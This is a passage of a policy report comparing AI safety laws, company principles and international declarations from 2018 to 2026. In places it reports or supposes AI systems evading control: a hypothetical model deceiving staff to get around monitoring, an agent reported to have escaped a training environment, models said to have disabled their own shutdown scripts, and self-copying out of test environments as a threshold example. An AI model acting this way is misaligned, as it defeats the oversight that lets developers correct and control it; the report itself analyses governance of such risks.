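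- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Like the EU's rules, this definition does not depend on whether AGI is possible. It covers active loss of control but not passive loss, because a society could slowly hand over its decisions to AI without any single incident.

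The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

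SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. The law mainly requires developers to publish their plans and penalizes them for misleading the public about those plans.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 used the term "critical harm" and a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to the California law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

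Trump's December 2025 order on a national AI framework set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so California's SB 53 is harder for a new administration to remove than Biden's 2023 order was, though Congress could override the state law.

### Bills before Congress

Some members of Congress want national requirements for AI. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the Senate in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in federal testing before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The tests would cover dangers including loss of control. The Congressional Research Service also lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require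 evaluation of certain models before use, and a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency and security testing for frontier models.

Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Quick action is unlikely. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, accepted that AI needed guardrails but said Congress would not lead on AI safety regulation, according to an Axios report that Chen cites.

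### Why there is no single Western position

Suppose a large company in San Francisco sells a model in Europe that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside any test, the model deceives the company's staff to get around their monitoring, in a way that clearly makes a catastrophe more likely. California requires the company to report this within 15 days. The EU requires the company to have assessed and reduced the risk of loss of control, and can fine it if it did not. The federal principles require nothing of the company unless it has a federal contract, and even then the Unbiased AI Principles are about truthfulness and neutrality.

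Western governments also disagree about aims. The EU and California treat loss of control as a risk that developers must prepare for, while the US president has dismissed the worst scenarios and his government refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A comparison of China with "the West" therefore needs to specify which Western government it means, and when. For example, a description of the American position based on Biden's order in December 2024 would have been out of date a month later.

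## Principles issued by AI companies

Some of the most specific promises about advanced AI come from the companies that build it, but those companies can withdraw them. Google and OpenAI published their principles in 2018. Google has since deleted its list of things it would not build, and OpenAI has left its most unusual promise out of a newer set of principles. Since 2024 companies have also made joint commitments, one set arranged by the British and South Korean governments and another by a Chinese industry alliance.

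### Google's exclusions, 2018 to 2025

Google wrote its principles after a dispute with its staff over Project Maven, in which it had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) described months of debate inside the company.

In June 2018 Google published seven objectives for its AI: it should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that fit these principles. Google also listed four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy, but removed that list in February 2025. Its *AI Principles* now has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

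| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | No technologies "likely to cause overall harm"; where there is a material risk, only if benefits substantially outweigh it | Build where likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
| Weapons | None whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | No exclusion |
| Surveillance | None "violating internationally accepted norms" | No exclusion |
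| International law and human rights | No technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | "Appropriate" oversight and due diligence to align with those principles |
| Human control | AI "subject to appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |

Google's old exclusion on weapons was narrower than it looks. Google could have argued that the principal purpose of software for sorting drone footage is to recognise objects, even if an officer later uses the results to choose a target. It also said in 2018 that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. But it would have had to refuse some requests, such as one from a defence ministry for software to steer a missile. Under the 2025 principles, it can weigh the benefits of such a request against the risks and accept.

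In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the revision. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies now published common frameworks, and that there was global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

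Only the last argument directly concerns weapons. If democracies need good military AI, a company that refuses to build any leaves the work to others. This argument is serious, but it doesn't explain why the surveillance exclusion had to be removed, since it covered only surveillance that breaks international norms. Hassabis and Manyika did not mention either deletion. When AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the news agency to the same post, according to Fortune (2025). In a letter to the company, Senator Markey's office criticised the post's language as vague.

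Neither version of the principles mentions AGI or loss of control. In the post of February 2025, however, Hassabis and Manyika saw AGI "coming into sharper focus". Google loosened its rules on what customers may do with its AI, but on the day of the post it also updated its Frontier Safety Framework, a separate set of procedures for its most capable models, to address the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control.

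### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and committed OpenAI to spreading its benefits widely, doing the research needed to make AGI safe, staying at the cutting edge and cooperating with other institutions.

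OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with the project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

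OpenAI's Charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a careful rival that is closer to building AGI. The promise would normally apply if the rival had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would have to estimate those odds, decide whether the rival was careful enough, and admit that it was behind. It would lose a great deal of money if it found that all three conditions were met. The Charter also leaves open what "assisting" means, which could be anything from lending researchers to handing over computing power.

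A bigger problem is that the OpenAI Charter seems to assume a single leading project. In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all close to the frontier. If OpenAI had stopped competing with Anthropic, Google would still have been competing, and Anthropic would have had little more time for precautions.

OpenAI repeated the promise in later years, for example in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, but left it out of a new set of principles in April 2026, as Euronews (2026) reported. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* found that the focus had shifted from the Charter's concerns towards economic questions, such as who benefits from automation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. This is hard to reconcile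 with the 2018 promise, because helping the leading project finish first would help it get the ring.

OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the Charter, which was still on its website in June 2026 with the clause intact, but its newer principles give a rival little reason to rely on the clause. OpenAI was still developing its own frontier models in November 2026, so it had not stepped aside for anyone.

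*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit business. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter didn't contain the word either, although the next sentence referred to "safe and beneficial AGI".

### The Seoul commitments and their Chinese counterpart

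At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the full text, which has eight numbered commitments. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

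The commitments are about procedure, and a company fills in the substance. For example:

1. A company decides in advance what it would find intolerable, such as a model that copies itself out of a test environment in more than 1 attempt in 20.
2. It tests a new model, and the model succeeds in 3 attempts out of 20.
3. It restricts the model's access to networks and tests again.
4. If the model now stays within the limit, the company may go ahead. If no safeguard is enough, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
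5. It publishes an account of how it carried out these steps, but may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would increase the risk.

The fourth step is a promise to stop, which very few sets of principles contain. But each company sets its own thresholds, as under the EU's Code of Practice. The signatories agreed that home governments should contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate", but no government has to approve them.

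The companies referred throughout to "severe risks" and did not mention loss of control. A signatory could therefore meet its commitment by publishing a framework that covers biological weapons and cyberattacks but not self-copying models. The governments' statement at Seoul was more specific, giving AI's ability to evade human oversight as an example of a severe risk, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

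Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the commitments in Seoul. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, called the absence of the others a substantial limitation but did not attribute it to a lack of interest. It reported that the commitments' creators had approached Chinese companies only in the lead-up to the summit. More Chinese companies, including MiniMax, appeared on the British government's list in February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

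AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that in December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which operates under a state research academy called CAICT, released safety commitments signed by 17 companies. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), they committed to set up safety and risk management teams, test models rigorously, protect data, secure infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research.

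| | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | UK and South Korean governments | Chinese industry alliance under a state academy |
| First signatories | 16, of which one was Chinese | 17, all Chinese |
| Testing | Before release and, as appropriate, during training | Rigorous model testing |
| Staff | Assign roles and sufficient resources | Set up safety and risk management teams |
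| When to stop | If safeguards can't keep risks below the company's thresholds | Not among the listed duties |
| Loss of control | Not named | Not among the listed duties |
| Legal penalty | None | None |

AI Frontiers judged that the Chinese promises largely mirror those of companies elsewhere. They do on testing, staffing and transparency. The main difference is that the Chinese promises set no threshold above which a model is too dangerous to release. A signatory that tested a model thoroughly and found it dangerous would have kept its promise on testing, but would have to decide for itself whether to release the model.

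In a 2019 draft pledge, translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the alliance had already asked companies to ensure that people could supervise a system and promptly take it over "to avoid the negative effects of loss of system control". The drafters probably meant malfunctions, such as a driverless car that stops responding, but controls built to follow the clause would also be useful against a more capable system.

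In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several research institutions announced an expanded version, the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework. According to the Chinese security site 安全内参, the new version added international cooperation and the prevention of risks from frontier AI. CAICT said it would work with the signatories to put the framework into practice through disclosure, testing and verification.

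### How far the signatories kept their word

The promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is the easiest to check. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, listed published policies in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Soon after the deadline, the list included 12 developers, although xAI's policy was only a draft. Six signatories had published nothing: the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, as well as Inflection AI, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices.

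All three Chinese signatories missed the deadline for publishing a policy, but so did three others, including Mistral, one of Europe's leading developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still counted 12 published policies when Google DeepMind's framework had reached its third version. The deadline apparently prompted the companies that were willing to publish, but had little effect on the rest once it had passed.

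Scorecards also assess the quality of companies' practices. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade seven companies. Anthropic did best with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. xAI and Meta each got a D, and the two Chinese companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek, failed. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent existential harm. In the institute's next edition, that December, the lower group included the American companies xAI and Meta as well as the Chinese companies Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek.

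These grades need careful reading because the institute campaigns against superintelligence and graded much more than the Seoul promises. The scorecard also relies largely on public documents, so it gives little credit to a company that shows its tests to a regulator but not to the public. This affects Chinese companies more than most. DeepSeek and others reported in July 2025 on how they were carrying out the AIIA commitments, though these were their own accounts. Still, every company got low marks for existential safety, so differences in disclosure between countries can't explain those marks.

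California's SB 53 has since made some of these promises mandatory for large frontier developers, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for similar frameworks. Both affect American laboratories more than Zhipu or DeepSeek, which do little business in California.

### An experiment with an ethics code

A framework can require a test or block a release. If most sets of principles have any effect, it is because engineers read them and make better decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether this happens, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists.

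The researchers gave 11 short ethical dilemmas from software work to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked how they would respond. They told some participants to consider the ACM's code of ethics in their decisions, and gave a control group no such instruction. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018) that there was "no significant difference in the results".

With 168 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. If the two groups were equal, each had 84 people. Suppose about half of the people in each group would choose the more ethical answer to a dilemma. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then

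√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 84 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 84) ≈ 0.077,

or about 8 percentage points. A code that changed the minds of 1 person in 20 would be lost in the noise on any one dilemma, while a code that changed the minds of 1 in 4 would probably have shown up. So the result is good evidence against a large effect, and says little about a small one.

The participants also answered on paper, with no job or bonus at stake. I expect a code to do worse under real pressure, but a real employer can also enforce its code with a review board or the threat of dismissal, and the experiment included neither.

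It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that reviews software engineering research, reports a more encouraging side result. Participants who knew of a news story about a similar unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same. The sample was very small, and people who follow such stories may already care more about ethics. But the result is consistent with what happened at Google, where employees objected to a particular military project before the company had any AI principles.

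### Limits on superintelligence, November and December 2026

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under the proposal, the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

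OpenAI's 2018 Charter responded to the worry about a race by committing the company to stop competing and help the leader. The new proposal would instead let all companies continue but require them to stop at the same threshold until they could show it was safe to cross.

For the line, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. If it gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens of a text, then

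log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N,

and perplexity is e raised to that number. For a text of three tokens to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower score.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, examines the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on code that the company had kept out of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested the measure a week earlier and published the company's scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

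That makes the position of the first limit very important. If companies had agreed to stop 0.078 below the latest model, they would have reached that limit in about three and a half years at the old pace (0.078 ÷ 0.022) but in only six months at the new one (0.078 ÷ 0.156). Altman and Brockman said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they did not propose a figure. Constantin points out that they also did not name a penalty or anyone to check compliance. Perplexity has no natural point at which a model overtakes people, so a limit "relative to people" would need some other measurement to define it.

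OpenAI can point to some conduct in support of the proposal. By its own account, an agent got out of a training environment, and the company responded in September by halting both training and tests of its strongest models, which set it back against its competitors. On the same day as the proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic was delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are modest, but an outsider could in principle check them, unlike the promise in the Charter.

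Anthropic replied to the measurement proposal on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve (loss is another name for log-perplexity) and offered to work on shared measures. But he had three objections to relying on loss alone, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes in detail. He thought the aim should be to avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

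His first objection is that loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model.

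Kaplan also argued that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. He added that a limit on only the first stage of training would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

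The figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 show that loss can't be the only measure, though they don't show that it is useless. Kaplan would keep it and have companies track three other things as well: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring would be the hardest to measure, since a model that has it may also mislead its testers.

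## Declarations between governments, 2023 to 2026

A limit on perplexity would do little good if only American or only Chinese companies observed it. Only governments can make rules that apply to companies in both countries, and since 2023 they have issued a series of joint declarations on AI. Almost none of these creates a legal duty. Governments gave their most serious warning, about "catastrophic" harm, at the first AI summit in 2023, but by 2025 their summit declarations no longer named severe risks. China has also issued its own texts, which call for human control of AI but make many more demands about development. In 2026 the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at three meetings but put very little in writing.

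### The AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United Kingdom, the United States and China, agreed to the *Bletchley Declaration*. They focused on frontier models and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

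The signatories expected such harm to come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act includes the same phrase in a list of risks that it attributes to "international approaches". Wording that China and the United States had both accepted therefore entered EU law within a year, though not in the Act's binding articles.

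The promises at Bletchley were much weaker than the warning. Governments agreed to identify shared risks, study them, and develop policies that could differ with national circumstances. These commitments were so general that a country would have had trouble breaking them. On the second day a smaller group, which included the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU but not China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help to test new models before release.

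At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a short declaration on safety, innovation and inclusion. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer statement. The United States and the United Kingdom supported both texts. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the statement.

The ministers in Seoul wrote of "severe" rather than "catastrophic" risks, but described them more precisely. The risks included models that could meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. Unlike "catastrophic harm", these capabilities are specific enough to test. An evaluator can check, for example, whether a model copies itself to another server when given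 the chance. The ministers also intended to define thresholds above which a model would pose a severe risk without safeguards, and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, along with the EU and the African Union. The statement contained no such thresholds. Its priorities were wider access, ethics, competition, jobs, the environment and international cooperation. On safety, the signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but named no severe risk.

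The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the Paris statement, apparently for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address hard questions about national security.

All three countries signed again in New Delhi in February 2026, with 83 others and two international organisations. The declaration has seven themes, including access to computing power, economic growth, skills and energy efficiency. Under the theme of trust, the signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and stressed voluntary measures led by industry. The day before its release, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United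 States agreed to nothing in the declaration that conflicted with this position.

| Summit | China | United States | United Kingdom | Wording on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | "Severe risks", with weapons and evasion of oversight as examples |
| Paris, 2025 | Signed | Refused | Refused | None |
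| New Delhi, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | None |

The growth from 28 signatory countries to 86 explains some of this change, because more governments had to agree on the text. But the Bletchley group already included Brazil, China, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and all of them accepted the word "catastrophic". I think the hosts' priorities mattered more. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, France held an "action" summit and India an "impact" summit, and each host drafted its text to match. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 also removed one of the main supporters of the earlier language. The evidence of danger had not weakened, and by 2026 even China's standards committee was citing models that had disabled their own shutdown scripts.

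### The G7's Hiroshima principles

Two days before Bletchley, the G7 leaders published eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, along with a longer code of conduct. The G7 members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also took part. The work had begun at a summit in Hiroshima during Japan's presidency. China is not a G7 member and was not involved.

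The summit declarations mostly cover what governments should do, but the Hiroshima principles are for developers. A company that follows them tests its models before and after release, publishes their capabilities and limits, shares information about incidents, explains its risk policies, protects its models from theft and helps people recognise AI-generated content. It also works on problems such as climate change and health, supports technical standards, and protects personal data and intellectual property.

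The G7 code lists the risks to test for, including weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The last item also appears almost word for word in recital 110 of the AI Act. The G7 leaders added that it is not acceptable to develop or deploy systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security, and human rights". This is close to a red line, but the G7 left each company to judge which risks are substantial.

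A company that ignores the principles faces no penalty. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting scheme in which companies answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code, and it publishes the answers. Customers and journalists can compare the answers, though these are the companies' own accounts.

The G7's leaders have since paid the process less attention. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that officials updated the reporting scheme in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in any of their texts at Évian in June. The leaders invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral to lunch. Their declarations covered children's online safety, among other subjects, and the discussions of AI were mainly about supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure.

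### China's texts of 2023 to 2025

Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, at a forum for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The initiative calls for AI to always remain under human control, for testing based on risk level, and for AI systems that people can review, monitor and trace. China also supported discussion of an international AI institution within the UN.

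Most of the initiative's sharper language is about relations between states. It says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. Companies that supply AI abroad should respect the host country's sovereignty and obey its laws, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs. The initiative also opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. The United States had tightened its controls on exports of AI chips to China the day before China announced the initiative.

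Sovereignty in this sense protects governments from one another. An American company offering a chatbot in China would have to follow Chinese rules on political content, and a Chinese company offering one in Germany would have to follow the AI Act. The principle doesn't protect citizens from their own government. A state that used face recognition against an ethnic minority could even cite it to tell foreign critics that the matter was an internal affair.

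China's annual World AI Conference issued the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* in July 2024. It covers AI development first, then safety, governance, public participation and quality of life. The declaration calls for the UN to have the primary role in AI governance and for developing countries to have more say. Three days earlier, the UN General Assembly had adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, or helping poorer countries get the skills, data and computing power to use AI. More than 140 countries, including the United States, sponsored the resolution.

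In July 2025 China published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* at the same annual conference, three days after Trump released an action plan for winning the AI race. The Chinese plan's stated principles include respect for sovereignty, a focus on development, and safety and controllability. Most of its 13 points are about infrastructure, industry, data, energy, standards and training. The main point on safety calls for risk assessments, stricter management of riskier systems, shared information about threats, and emergency response.

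This emphasis on development fits what many poorer governments want. A country with few engineers and hardly any advanced chips will worry about being left out of AI well before it worries about losing control of a frontier model it could not have built. Some people will also read the emphasis as a bid for votes at the UN, and the complaints about supply chains plainly serve Chinese industry.

### The chair's statement of July 2026

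Xi opened the 2026 conference in Shanghai, which officials, executives and researchers from more than 100 countries and international organisations attended. China then issued a 15-point statement, which Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) gives in full. The host of a diplomatic meeting writes a chair's statement on its own authority and the guests do not sign it, so a government's attendance at Shanghai is not evidence that it agreed with the text.

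Four of the 15 points, the seventh to the tenth, are mainly about danger. The first six cover innovation, the use of AI in industry, open-source models, data, energy and employment. The last five cover the UN, trade, capacity-building, standards and cultural diversity. The chair mentioned the rights of workers and the equal rights of countries, but not human rights. The statement does not refer to superintelligence, extinction or catastrophe.

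The human control clause, in point 7, calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, so that AI "always remains under human control". Xi listed the same measures in his speech at the conference. The clause applies to every AI system without exception, which makes it stronger than the Seoul ministers' description of a risk. But the chair did not define control or say who must keep it. An engineer could claim to follow the clause by ensuring that an operator can switch a system off, and a party official could claim to follow it by ensuring that the system never produces forbidden content.

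In point 8, the chair warned that frontier models could threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and wrote that "Global leading AI enterprises" should proceed with prudence, give their models the necessary guardrails, deploy them safely and guard against "systemic risks". This is the most direct demand on frontier developers in any of China's international texts. Point 8 describes in detail only the danger to computer systems and infrastructure, and does not mention biological weapons or models that deceive their developers. The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk", but the Chinese chair did not, and also left companies to interpret "prudence" and "necessary".

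Point 9 covers AI agents and is the most practical of the three. Agents "must" have clearly defined authority, limits on their behaviour, and mechanisms for tracing their actions and raising an alert. The English text uses "must" in only one other place, about training AI professionals.

A shipping company that lets an agent pay its bills could comply as follows:

1. It gives the agent authority to pay invoices of up to $5,000 from known suppliers.
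2. It blocks the agent from opening accounts, changing its own permissions or hiring other agents.
3. It records every action in a log.
4. It sends an alert to a member of staff when the agent attempts something outside its limits.

These steps would prevent many costly mistakes, as long as the agent can't edit its log or persuade an employee to raise its limit. The chair also asked for stronger "endogenous security capacity", meaning security built into the agent, but did not explain how to check it.

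The third version of China's national safety framework, issued two months later, was blunter about loss of control than the Shanghai statement. A foreign reader who knew only the statement would underestimate how seriously Chinese experts take this risk.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

At the same conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed it a year earlier. Caixin Global (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders. It also reports that WAICO is independent of the UN, although the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing.

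WAICO's stated principles are the aims of the UN Charter, respect for sovereignty and for "the diversity of civilizations", equality, multilateralism, joint consultation, and cooperation that benefits everyone. They cover how member states should treat one another. They set no standards for AI systems and do not include human control.

WAICO's job is to help poorer countries develop, use and govern AI. The chair's statement describes no inspectors, licences or penalties, and a body founded on respect for sovereignty would find it hard to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, can inspect nuclear plants because states have signed agreements that allow it to. Even if WAICO gained such powers, they would apply to few frontier laboratories, because none of the founders that Caixin Global names has a company near the frontier and the United States is not a member.

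China can still make membership attractive. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training offer is modest. If China shared the places equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main alliance of developing countries at the UN, each would get about 37, or seven or eight a year.

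The United States is building a rival network, called Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories to its non-binding declaration, ten of which joined in June 2026. Those ten include Kazakhstan, whose president also offered to host WAICO's Central Asia office, so a middle-sized country can evidently take part in both networks.

### The UN's dialogue and scientific panel

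The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting at which all 193 member states can discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaigners. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 expert members and reviews the evidence. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

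The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part. The American delegate, an adviser in the White House science office, emphasised adoption, growth and liberty. The EU wanted a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

The speeches show a difference over human rights that is easy to miss in the joint texts. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China did not contain the words "human rights", "dignity" or "freedom". Japan, a G7 member, also left out human rights, so the division isn't simply between China and the West.

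The organisers had also collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This supports the view that China's emphasis on development appeals to governments. It also suggests that a forum where governments decide will give safety less weight than the researchers, companies and campaigners attending would like.

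The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, presented its first report in Geneva. The panel found that AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, and that reliable methods of control were not keeping up. It warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger is clear. It also estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Any effective limit on computing power would therefore depend mostly on those two governments.

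The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence. That makes the findings harder for a government to dismiss, but somebody else has to decide what policies should follow from them. The Dialogue is the natural place to do this, but its next session is not until 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, ten months after the first. If agents' capacity keeps doubling every four to seven months, the rate the panel gives, it will have multiplied by about 2.7 to 5.7 between the two sessions.

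The UN has no plan to negotiate a treaty on AI through the Dialogue. The Dialogue's first chairs finished their work in September with an 18-page summary, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, under new chairs. In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the Center on International Cooperation at New York University expects the new chairs to look for common understandings on priorities. The Center argues that the membership that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every member will accept.

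### The American and Chinese presidents, May to September 2026

Talks between the United States and China, which own most of the computing power, have moved faster, though they had made little progress before. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to an official dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). They signed nothing on AI, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

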